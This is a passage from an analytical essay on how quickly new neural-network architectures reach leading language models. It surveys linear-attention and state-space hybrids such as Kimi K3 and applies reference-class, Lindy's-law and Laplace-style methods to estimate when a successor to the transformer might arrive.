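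These totals leave out failed experiments, so researchers used at least this much computation. The innovations themselves may require less, since researchers with less computing power would have found ways to use less. About half the innovations in the catalogue would still have been possible under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2.

The trend probably makes recent lags look shorter. When inventors test an idea on a large model before publishing it, they do work that used to follow the paper, so the whole path from idea to leading model may be no quicker. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training budgets for notable models have grown even faster. If both trends hold, a convincing experiment takes a shrinking share of what a leading laboratory spends.

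### How much have the parts been worth?

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have made training perhaps ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes gains from the transformer itself and from finding good settings for it. Byrnes allows a factor of two or three for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes together, including RMSNorm, SwiGLU and RoPE, and another factor of two for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. Multiplying the upper figures gives nine. Byrnes treats grouped-query and multi-head latent attention separately, as ways to make long texts practical, and doesn't estimate their effect.

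As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips and 8 from better data. Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that the estimate is possible.

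Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models, first estimated a gain of three to five times, then raised the estimate after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the experiments had left out, and said that one of them, a new rule for updating parameters called Muon, gave a factor of two by itself. Another asked whether the experiments were too small to detect benefits that appear only in large models. I think this is the most serious objection, because small tests are the main evidence that the parts matter little. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) ran separate small experiments and found a combined gain of up to 3.5 times from changes that help at every scale. This result agrees with Byrnes but has the same weakness.

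Other readers thought the definition too narrow because it leaves out better data and the reinforcement learning that taught models to reason. Byrnes accepts that these matter and counts them elsewhere. His definition partly explains why other estimates are so much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. That figure measures how much less computation later models need to match earlier ones, and later developers can use better data and train on the output of stronger models.

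Even if Byrnes's estimate is several times too low, the gain came from many changes over eight years, and a laboratory lost little by skipping any one of them for a while. Slow adoption of SwiGLU is therefore poor evidence that laboratories would be slow to adopt a successor with an advantage as large as the transformer had over LSTMs.

### From parts to a successor

The short lags give forecasters a sense of how fast adoption can be. Meta and DeepSeek each put a new form of attention into a large model within a few months of its publication, so a laboratory that is already convinced of a design's value doesn't need years of engineering to adopt it. Convincing the laboratory may take much longer, as it did with mixture of experts.

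These lags are most useful for estimating how quickly a successor would be adopted if it replaced the transformer piece by piece. Moonshot went from Kimi Linear to Kimi K3 in nine months, which is within the range for changes to single parts. It could do this because linear attention can replace some of a transformer's layers and leave the rest in place. The catalogue doesn't show how long it would take to remove the last full attention layers.

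The catalogue also cannot show how likely the transformer is to be replaced, because it contains only transformers. A similar catalogue from 2016 would have listed attention as one more useful part of a recurrent network.

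## What has happened to the transformer's challengers?

No challenger has replaced the transformer in any leading model whose design is public. Some very large models are hybrids that combine linear attention or state-space layers with full attention, which makes up between a tenth and a quarter of the layers that move information between tokens. No leading model is known to use text diffusion or looped networks, even in part.

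The hybrids are recent. In mid-2023 Gwern, whose long bibliography of more efficient substitutes for attention goes back to 2018, concluded that none had superseded standard transformers "in more than a few niches".

### What a fixed-size state forgets

According to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 320 gigabytes to store the keys and values for a text of a million tokens. Linear attention instead keeps a running sum in a matrix that stays the same size however long the text is.

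The cost shows up when the model looks something up. Leave out the transformation $\phi$, so that the layer adds $k_i v_i^\top$ to its matrix for each token, and suppose every key has length one. If a later query matches the key of token $j$ exactly, the layer returns

$$S_t^\top k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The first term is the value being looked up, and the sum is interference from all the other tokens. The interference is guaranteed to be zero only if the other keys are at right angles to $k_j$. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ keys at right angles to each other, so in a text of more than $d$ tokens, the values of some tokens must mix. Full attention stores every key and value separately, and its softmax can put nearly all the weight on a single value.

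Later versions use the space better. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, describe several, including DeltaNet, which compares the new value with what the matrix already returns for that key and writes only the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top$$

Here $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the correction. Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the old matrix at each step by a learned factor, which removes outdated information. The Kimi Delta Attention in Kimi K3 learns separate factors for different parts of the matrix, but none of these changes makes the matrix larger.

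State-space models came from control theory and run into the same limit. S4, published in October 2021, used the update $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$ with the same matrices for every token and read its output as $y_t = C h_t$. Starting from an empty state and substituting each step into the next gives

$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} C A^k B\, x_{t-k}$$

This is a convolution, which a computer can calculate for all positions at once, so S4 trained faster than older recurrent networks. However, its fixed matrices apply the same rule to every token, important or not. In Mamba, published in December 2023, the matrices depend on the current token, so the network can retain a name and let a filler word fade. This rules out the convolution, so Mamba uses a different parallel algorithm.

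Fichtl and colleagues cite proofs of this limit for copying and lookup, which even shallow transformers can manage.

### Two challengers that keep attention

A text diffusion model can generate tokens out of order. It starts from a row of masked tokens, predicts all of them at once, keeps the most probable predictions and repeats the process on the rest. Google researchers adapted diffusion to text in July 2021. Dubach reports that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, matches Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size, and that Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion produced 1,479 tokens per second. In late 2025 a team at the Chinese company Ant Group released a version of LLaDA with 100 billion parameters, the largest well-documented text diffusion model.

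LLaDA's network is still a transformer, with the mask over later positions removed, so it keeps exact recall. But it can't easily reuse stored keys and values. An ordinary language model computes them once per token, whereas in a diffusion model the unfinished parts of the text keep changing, so each pass has to recompute much of the work or approximate it. Reported speeds therefore depend a lot on the number of passes, and fewer passes usually mean worse text.

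Looped networks send their internal vectors through the same layers several times before writing a token. The Universal Transformer introduced this in July 2018. A related method, from Meta in December 2024, feeds the last internal vector back in as the next input, in place of a written token. The loop still includes attention, so these networks also keep exact recall. Each extra pass takes about as much computation as the first, and any reasoning in the loop is not in words.

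Published looped language models have stayed small. One from February 2025, led by researchers at the University of Maryland, had 3.5 billion parameters and trained on 800 billion tokens. ByteDance later trained one with 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. Looped models are probably the challenger most important for safety researchers to follow, because looping is meant to directly reduce the need to reason in text, which Korbak and colleagues rely on. These models could also succeed without anyone calling them a new architecture.

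### Tests with the training data held fixed

Developers usually change their data, training method and architecture together, so it is hard to tell which change made a new model better. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) ran the first large comparison that held the data fixed. They trained models of about 8 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which guessing scores 25%. With five worked examples in the prompt, the transformer scored 46.3%, while the state-space models Mamba and Mamba-2 scored 28.0% and 29.2%. Both state-space models were barely better than guessing, although they slightly beat the transformer's average on five other common tests.

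Most of that gap closed with more training. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 48.7%, compared with the transformer's 50.1%. But pure state-space models remained worse at lookup, and kept failing to find a given person's number in a long phone book regardless of the amount of training.

Waleffe and colleagues fixed this with a hybrid that has only 4 attention layers, alongside 24 Mamba-2 layers and 28 feed-forward layers. It beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average and by 3.5 on MMLU. A version extended to long texts looked up numbers perfectly in a phone book of more than 150,000 tokens. The hybrids still struggled with three tests that required combining several documents.

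The newest comparison at a similar size favours hybrids more strongly. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, with three Gated DeltaNet layers to each attention layer. The model matched Olmo 3, an otherwise similar transformer, on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. The paper calls this strong evidence for hybrids over pure transformers. But Gated DeltaNet replaced sliding-window layers, in which each token attends only to recent tokens. The result shows that linear layers work better than sliding-window layers as the part of a model that saves compute, but it does not show how the hybrid would compare with a model that uses full attention in every layer.

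Zhang and colleagues did make that comparison for Kimi Linear, and Kimi Linear won. But it uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so the test was modest in scale by the standards of leading models.

Halving the tokens is roughly a twofold compute-equivalent gain if each token takes about the same compute to process. The estimates of the transformer's gain over LSTMs at 2017 budgets ranged from 7-fold to 80-fold. A twofold gain on one exam is useful, but a laboratory that ignored it could make up the difference with a larger budget. A laboratory using LSTMs in 2018 could hardly have done that.

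The stronger commercial argument for hybrids is that they cost less to run. Only full attention layers store keys and values for every token, so keeping a quarter of those layers cuts that storage by 75%, the saving Zhang and colleagues report. In Dubach's example, storage would fall from 320 gigabytes to 80. Kimi Linear also generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

Theory gives reasons to keep both full attention and linear layers. *Olmo Hybrid* proves that hybrids can represent certain problems related to evaluating computer code that neither transformers nor Gated DeltaNet can represent alone. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* shows that even exponentially many extra linear layers add only marginally to what a given number of full attention layers can do. These results don't conflict, because they concern different problems. A developer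 can gain from adding linear layers but may not be able to use them to make up for missing attention.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (November 2026) suggests why trained hybrids fail when either part is removed. It reports that the linear layers help build the query and the full attention layers carry out the lookup.

### From Jamba to Kimi K3

The Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, the first large hybrid of this kind, in March 2024. One in eight of its token-mixing layers used attention and the rest were Mamba layers. According to HackerNoon's *Inside Jamba's Architecture*, AI21 chose that ratio after small experiments in which it performed about as well as a mix with more attention and needed less computation. In another experiment, with 7-billion-parameter models and 50 billion tokens, pure Mamba lagged slightly behind pure attention, and the hybrid had a lower loss than either throughout.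 Fichtl and colleagues report that Jamba's stored keys and values for 256,000 tokens take up 4 gigabytes, against 32 for a comparable transformer, which is the eightfold saving one would expect from the ratio.

NVIDIA, where most of Waleffe's team worked, followed with the Nemotron-H hybrids in 2025. Hybrids were appealing for their speed. Waleffe and colleagues had predicted that theirs would generate tokens up to eight times as fast as a transformer. Nemotron-H's largest successor, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters. Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, the largest well-documented state-space hybrid, has 560 billion. Tencent reported in May 2025 that the model ranked seventh on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

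The Chinese company MiniMax was early to use linear attention in a large model. MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025 with 456 billion parameters, used a form of linear attention called Lightning Attention in seven of every eight layers and full attention in the eighth. Fichtl and colleagues describe the model as competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time, with texts of up to four million tokens. Nine months later, MiniMax released M2, which used full attention in all 62 layers.

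Sun, M2's pretraining lead, explained the choice of full attention in a blog post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The earlier hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the day, but at larger scale they were clearly worse at reasoning that links several facts. MiniMax then built substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them, but Sun did not trust those tests to predict performance at still larger scale. Linear attention was also more sensitive to rounding in low-precision arithmetic, and the software for reusing work between requests supported it poorly.

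*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) later published numbers for a different substitute, sliding-window layers in place of some of the full attention. MMLU scores hardly changed, at 85.6 with the windows and 85.5 without. On a task of extracting common words, both versions scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the version with windows scored 72 and the one without scored 90.

These numbers are weak evidence against linear attention, because a sliding window discards distant text outright. MiniMax also converted models partway through training. Sun observes that many long-range attention patterns form early and that later training can hardly change them, so the damage may have come from converting late. Picking the right layers to convert is also hard. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) frames it as choosing which $K$ of a model's $L$ layers keep full attention.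 There are about 53 trillion ways to choose 15 layers out of 60.

MiniMax described its linear hybrid's reasoning deficits but did not publish comparable scores. Its post is still the most informative report of a failure in this history, because MiniMax had every reason to want its own design to work. Scholak, whose team builds hybrids, thought the post strengthened the case for them, because so many of the obstacles lay in testing and software. That is fair about the software but too generous about the testing, because a laboratory paying for a large run wants to avoid exactly this kind of risk, a deficit that appears only at scale.

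MiniMax has since moved to a third option, sparse attention. It plans for its next series of models to process each token using only selected parts of the earlier text, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

Unlike MiniMax, other Chinese developers were adopting linear attention in the same months. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-Next in September 2025, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full attention layer, and Kimi Linear came out within a week of MiniMax's explanation. Raschka remarks in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that M2 could have been the turning point at which linear attention stopped looking worth pursuing.

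Alibaba then used the Qwen3-Next design in Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model released in February 2026. Fifteen of its 60 layers use full attention, according to Qwen's model card. Alibaba gave efficiency as the reason. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reports that the model generates text 8.6 times as fast as the company's previous flagship, Qwen3-Max, at 32,000 tokens and 19 times as fast at 256,000. Much of this speedup must come from the new model's smaller size, since Qwen3-Max has over a trillion parameters. But the advantage more than doubles as the text gets longer, which is consistent with using less full attention. Both models scored 68.7 on a test of reasoning over long documents, while the best closed model in the comparison, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 74.0.

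The approach reached the frontier in July 2026 with Kimi K3. *Kimi K3* reports that 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 use full attention. On the same kind of long-document test, the model scored 74.7, higher than all five models Moonshot compared it with, including GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.7 and Claude Fable 5 at 70.0. Moonshot reported these scores itself, but they at least show no obvious loss of performance on long texts. Outside rankings also placed the model near the top. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* cites Artificial Analysis, which ranked it fourth of 580 models with 57.1 points, against 59.9 for Fable 5. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it also led Chatbot Arena's web development leaderboard within hours of its launch.

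Moonshot also had to solve one of the software problems on Sun's list. The company said in its launch post that Kimi Delta Attention made it harder to reuse work between requests, and that it had written an implementation for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Moonshot also reported that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, but this figure includes the effects of sparser experts, other design changes and better data as well as the new attention.

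| Model | Date | Parameters | Cheaper layers | Full attention, as a share of token-mixing layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | March 2024 | 52 billion | Mamba | 1 in 8 (12.5%) |
| Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid | June 2024 | 8 billion | Mamba-2 | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion | Lightning Attention | 1 in 8 (12.5%) |
| Nemotron-H | Spring 2025 | 56 billion | Mamba-2 | 10 of 64 (16%) |
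| Hunyuan-TurboS | May 2025 | 560 billion | Mamba-2 | 7 of 64 (11%) |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 80 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 (25%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 230 billion | None | 62 of 62 (100%) |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 48 billion | Kimi Delta Attention | 1 in 4 (25%) |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Olmo Hybrid | April 2026 | 7 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 (25%) |
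| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93 (26%) |

The share of full attention layers, shown in the last column, roughly doubled over time in this list, from about an eighth to a quarter. It should have shrunk if hybrids were a stage on the way to dropping attention. Some of the change comes from the switch from Mamba to DeltaNet designs, whose developers settled on a different ratio, so it may not be a trend. Still, nothing in the list suggests that hybrids are about to drop their remaining full attention layers.

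Developers may instead replace the full-attention layers with sparse ones. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts 101 model descriptions by the kinds of attention they use, and it lists two of the newer models, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, under both linear and sparse attention. If their sparse layers have replaced the full ones, these models no longer let every token attend to every other, though they still keep the earlier tokens available.

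### What the leaderboard survey counted

Fichtl and colleagues checked the leaderboards of one site, Chatbot Arena, on 2 October 2025. No model in any top ten was "known" to use an alternative architecture, and the only one in a top thirty was MiniMax-Text-01, which appeared once, for web development. This result is cited as proof that nothing has threatened the transformer, and Dubach misreports it as a check of the top ten models on every major benchmark that found no non-transformers.

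According to an update to their survey, "hybrids" had reached the top five for web development and the top twenty for text by 13 May 2026. The named examples, including DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma 4, mix full or compressed attention with sparse or sliding-window attention, but none of them uses linear attention or a state-space layer. Google's Gemma 3 already mixed sliding-window and full attention in early 2025, so part of the apparent change may come from a wider definition of "hybrid".

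Raschka's list gives a better idea of how common true hybrids are. By September 2026 it had 15 models with linear attention layers and 7 with Mamba or similar recurrent layers. One of those seven, xLSTM 7B, has no attention at all, which leaves 21 hybrids, or about a fifth of the list. The share among new releases is higher, because the list includes models as old as GPT-2. But the list counts small variants separately and can include only models whose developers describe their design.

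That last restriction matters most for the highest-ranked models. Leading closed laboratories rarely disclose their architectures, and most of the models at the top of Chatbot Arena in October 2025 were closed. The word "known" is therefore an important qualification in the survey. Outsiders learned that GPT-4 used a mixture of experts from a leak four months after the model's release, and a laboratory with tighter security might have kept the secret for years.

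Users can measure how a model's speed and price change with the length of the text, but sparse attention, better chips or a lower profit margin could produce the same pattern as linear attention. A closed model could already have dropped most of its full attention, or begun to loop, without outsiders knowing when. July 2026 is therefore the latest plausible date for the first use of linear attention in a leading model.

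### Two lags for each challenger

Each challenger needs two measurements, one that counts hybrids with the transformer and one that counts only full replacement, because they give very different answers. The months in the table run from the first paper to first use in a leading model whose design is public, or to December 2026 if no such use had been observed by then.

| Challenger | First paper | Largest well-documented use | Months, if partial use counts | Months, if it must take over completely |
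|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | June 2020 | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 73 | At least 78, censored |
| State-space models | October 2021 | Hunyuan-TurboS, 560 billion | 43 | At least 62, censored |
| Text diffusion | July 2021 | LLaDA's 2025 version, 100 billion | At least 65, censored | At least 65, censored |
| Looped networks | July 2018 | Research models of about 3 billion | At least 101, censored | At least 101, censored |

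The two uncensored figures depend on which models count as leading. For linear attention, the lag would fall to 55 months if MiniMax-Text-01 counted, or to 68 if Qwen3.5 did, but neither has as strong a claim as Kimi K3. The state-space figure of 43 months is less certain because it relies on Tencent's account of a popularity vote. If Hunyuan-TurboS doesn't count, state-space models are a censored case in both columns.

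The lags also depend on the start date. Gwern's list includes a linear form of attention from 2018, and counting from that would add about a year and a half to the first row. Starting from a design that could match transformers changes the lags by much more, and shortens them. Hunyuan-TurboS came 17 months after Mamba, and Kimi K3 came nine months after Kimi Linear. Both lags are close to the 12 months between the transformer's first paper and the first GPT. Most of the wait for these two challengers was for a version good enough to use, which laboratories then adopted about as fast as they had adopted the transformer.

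That comparison makes the challengers look too successful, because OpenAI's first GPT had no recurrent layers. By the stricter standard of replacing the older layers completely, linear attention has already taken more than six times as long as the transformer did and has still not succeeded. The only model on Raschka's list without attention has 7 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many.

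## How can a few past intervals be turned into a probability?

A forecaster needs a rough estimate of the arrival time, which comes from the transformer's age, and one of the adoption lag, which comes from past adoptions. On simple assumptions, an architecture that nobody has invented yet has about a 12% chance of reaching leading models by December 2030. Other defensible assumptions put the chance between about 3% and about 60%. These probabilities and those below illustrate the method and are not forecasts.

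### Choosing comparable cases

In 1977 two psychologists distinguished between the kinds of evidence that a forecaster can use. Singular information, as Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called it, concerns the case at hand, such as a new architecture's test scores. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out. People rely mainly on singular information even when it is scanty, so Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction. The forecaster chooses a reference class of similar cases and finds their average outcome, $m$. An expert then makes an intuitive estimate, $g$, and the forecaster judges how well such estimates have predicted outcomes, on a scale $r$ from 0 to 1. The corrected estimate is

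$$m + r(g - m)$$

The six architectures that became dominant in their fields took four years on average to reach first use, counting from the later start dates. If an expert expects a new design to take one year and $r$ is 0.3, the corrected estimate is $4 + 0.3 \times (1 - 4) = 3.1$ years.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reduces the procedure to three steps: choose the class, find the distribution of its outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. His example is a team, including Kahneman, that set out to write a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed it would take 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. A forecast for a new architecture needs the same two facts about its class: how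 many succeeded and how long those took.

Many forecasters call this taking the outside view. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* recommends dropping the phrase because people now use it for so many other things.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. A broad class contains more cases, but they may have little in common with the case being forecast. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher could compare a new book with the author's other books, with books on the same topic or with all hardback novels. They also describe some questions as essentially unique, such as when a cure for leukaemia will be found. Flyvbjerg, whose work draws on hundreds of transport forecasts, warns that precedents are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies.

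A successor to the transformer could belong with whole architectures, whose median lag to first use is 2 or 12.5 years, depending on the start dates. If it could replace the transformer's layers a few at a time, it might belong with changes to single parts, whose median lag to a first large model is four months. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem of choosing a class, so a forecaster can't avoid it by treating probability as personal belief. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. The next architecture is a single case, so the best a forecaster can do is try several classes and report how far the answers differ.

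### From a random moment to Lindy's law

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned, as quoted in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000), that nothing made the timing of his visit special, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. In that case the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, which is a third of its age to three times its age. It came down 20 years after his visit, and Gott published the argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

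The same reasoning gives a formula for arrival time. Let $a$ be the time since the transformer appeared and $T$ the whole interval until an equally important architecture appears. If today is a random moment in that interval, the fraction already past, $u = a/T$, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The successor arrives within $x$ years if $T \leq a + x$, which is the same as $u \geq a/(a+x)$. Therefore

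$$P(\text{arrival within } x \text{ years}) = 1 - \frac{a}{a+x} = \frac{x}{a+x}$$

With $a = 9$, the chance is 25% within three years, 50% within nine and 75% within 27. Astral Codex Ten's three-year figure comes from this form of Lindy's law. The prediction is very imprecise, since its 95% interval runs from $a/39$ to $39a$, or from 12 weeks to 351 years.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports that such intervals have done well in tests. Of 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day the *Nature* paper appeared, 40 had closed by 2007, all within their limits. The intervals were also right for 295 of 313 world leaders, with one case undecided. But the upper limit is 1,521 times the lower one, so the intervals can pass these tests and still give very little information about when a particular play will close.

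### Which Lindy's law?

People state the law in two ways that disagree. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, writes the chance of lasting at least $x$ more years as

$$\left(\frac{a}{a+x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If the median remaining time always equals the age, as in Gott's argument, then $\alpha = 1$. If the mean remaining time equals the age, as in the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot's version, which gave the law its name, then $\alpha = 2$. Ord also discusses a model by Nassim Taleb that gives $\alpha = 1/2$, in which a thing's robustness changes at random until it falls to a fatal minimum.

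| Version, for a nine-year-old architecture | $\alpha$ | Median wait for a successor | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean remaining time equals age | 2 | 3.7 years | 44% |
| Median remaining time equals age | 1 | 9 years | 25% |
| Random drift in robustness | 1/2 | 27 years | 13% |

"Nine more years" can therefore mean a 44% chance within three years if nine is the mean, or a 25% chance if it is the median. In the first row, a few very long waits raise the mean far above the median.

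It's tempting to read the law as a claim that the transformer becomes harder to replace every year. Ord shows that the law can hold even if nothing about the transformer's position changes. Suppose a successor arrives at a constant rate $\lambda$ that nobody knows, and that every value from 0 to some maximum $K$ is equally likely at the outset. The chance of no successor by time $t$ is the average over all those rates:

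$$\frac{1}{K}\int_0^K e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1 - e^{-Kt}}{Kt} \approx \frac{1}{Kt}$$

The approximation holds once $Kt$ is large. Dividing the value at $a + x$ by the value at $a$ gives $a/(a+x)$, the same law. Each year without a successor is evidence that the rate is low, so the expected wait grows even though the true rate stays the same.

Lindy's law can hold even if the rate rises. If the rate grows in proportion to the time since 2017, with its scale unknown, Ord's analysis gives $\alpha = 2$, which yields the 44% figure. But if the rate grows exponentially, the tail of long waits disappears and the law no longer applies. A forecaster who thinks that research on new architectures speeds up exponentially therefore has reason not to use it.

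### The oldest dogs in the department

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's derivation is wrong. The present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the life of a phenomenon whose age is unknown. Once the forecaster learns the age, however, the right method is to start with the distribution of total lifetimes $T$ that seemed reasonable beforehand and rule out those shorter than the age. This gives Gott's formula only if the starting distribution has density proportional to $1/T^2$, which has no typical time scale. Caves concludes that the formula is the best available when, and only when, a forecaster can't identify such a time scale.

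The rule fails badly when the rate is known. In an example from Caves's earlier paper, an atom has been excited for 15 minutes, and such atoms stay excited for 20 minutes on average. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting at least another hour, but the true chance is $e^{-60/20}$, or 5%. Caves also collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in the same university department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that were over ten years old, giving him odds of two to one. Caves would win a bet if the dog died before reaching twice its age at the time. Gott declined, but Caves would have won all six bets.

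Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that the law works for a dog chosen at random. He also accepts that where statistics on past lifetimes exist, they may give narrower estimates. In practice, the two largely agree that the law is for people who have little else to go on. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* likewise recommends it for "conditions of true ignorance". Ord adds that the law remains well calibrated even where it is inaccurate. If someone guessed, in every year of each person's life, that the person had as long left as they had already lived, the guesses would be too high exactly as often as too low, but they would be very wrong for babies and the very old.

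Besides the transformer's age, forecasters know that the LSTM came 20 years before it and that many people are looking for a replacement. They also may not be asking at a random moment, since people may be asking about the transformer's successor now because hybrids have started to reach the frontier. Gott would not apply the rule at a wedding for a similar reason, as the guests are there to see a marriage begin. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes a related point about AGI. If the number of people interested in the question grows exponentially, a typical one of them lives near the end of the wait, and the median position is one doubling before the end.

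### Adding a little knowledge

Forecasters can add such knowledge to the starting distribution, or prior. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) presents a method for doing this to estimate when AGI will arrive. The method begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, the chance of success on the next trial after $n$ failures is $1/(n+2)$. After nine years without a successor to the transformer, the chance that one appears is 1 in 11 for the next year and 23% for the next three, close to the 25% from Lindy's law.

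Davidson's objection to Laplace's rule is that it implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. With trials of one month, the chance over ten years rises to 99%. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster set four inputs:

- the chance of success on the first trial
- how quickly failures should lower that chance
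- when the trials began
- what counts as a trial

Suppose the first trial has a chance of $1/N$, and the forecaster otherwise follows Laplace in how fast to learn from failure. After $n$ failures, the chance of success within the next $m$ trials is

$$\frac{m}{(N - 1 + n) + m}$$

This is Lindy's law with $N - 1$ years added to the age. Before any trial, the median wait is $N - 1$ years, so a forecaster can choose $N$ from a reference class. If the median is the 20 years from the LSTM to the transformer, the chance of a successor to the nine-year-old transformer within three years is $3/(20 + 9 + 3)$, or 9%. Adding this one past interval cuts the estimate by almost two-thirds, but the interval is a single case and may be no more reliable than Lindy's law.

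Changing what counts as a trial can move the estimate just as far in the other direction. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when a trial was a calendar year, 8% when it was a unit of research work and 15% when it was a unit of computation. For the transformer, if research effort had doubled every three years since 2017, the three periods so far would have contained one, two and four units of effort, and the next three years would contain eight. Replacing years with effort in Lindy's formula then gives $8/(7+8)$, or 53%.

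The method still assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that technology improves, so later trials should be more likely to succeed. Davidson compared the method with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models, the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines, but after a few decades it is within a factor of two of the simpler method's estimate. The transformer is less than ten years old, so this result may not apply to its successor. A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* raised a more basic objection, that research has no clear first trial to assign a probability to.

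### An adoption lag from one case

The adoption lag has at least one completed case. We assume for now that leading laboratories eventually adopt every architecture in the class, and that each architecture has the same constant chance per year, $\lambda$, of reaching the milestone. The usual prior for a rate of unknown size is proportional to $1/\lambda$, which gives equal weight to rates between 0.01 and 0.1 a year and rates between 0.1 and 1 a year.

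If $n$ architectures reached the milestone and the total time that all of them spent waiting was $T$ years, the probability of those observations is proportional to $\lambda^n e^{-\lambda T}$. Multiplying by the prior leaves a belief about the rate proportional to $\lambda^{n-1}e^{-\lambda T}$. For a known rate, the chance that the next lag exceeds $x$ years is $e^{-\lambda x}$. Averaging this over the possible rates gives

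$$P(\text{lag} > x) = \frac{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{n-1} e^{-\lambda (T+x)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{n-1} e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda} = \left(\frac{T}{T+x}\right)^n$$

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a closely related way to estimate the chance of an event from its past occurrences.

The transformer took three years to reach GPT-3, so $n = 1$ and $T = 3$. The next architecture then has a 25% chance of reaching the same milestone within one year of publication, 50% within three and 75% within nine. It has a 10% chance of taking more than 27 years. With a single case, the median equals the observed lag. If the milestone were instead the first GPT, which took one year, the chance of reaching it within three years would be 75%.

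Adding cases mainly lowers the probability of very long lags. The lags for the six architectures total 24 years when counted from their later start dates. With $n = 6$ and $T = 24$, the median predicted lag is still about three years, but the chance of a lag over 27 years falls from 10% to 1%. If the lags are counted from each architecture's earliest paper, they total 80 years and the median predicted lag is almost ten years.

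### Adoptions that have not happened

Censored cases also affect the estimate. The probability of waiting more than $s$ years is $e^{-\lambda s}$, so a censored case adds its $s$ years to the total waiting time but nothing to the count of adoptions. Suppose the forecaster has two cases, the transformer, which was adopted after three years, and another architecture that has waited three years so far.

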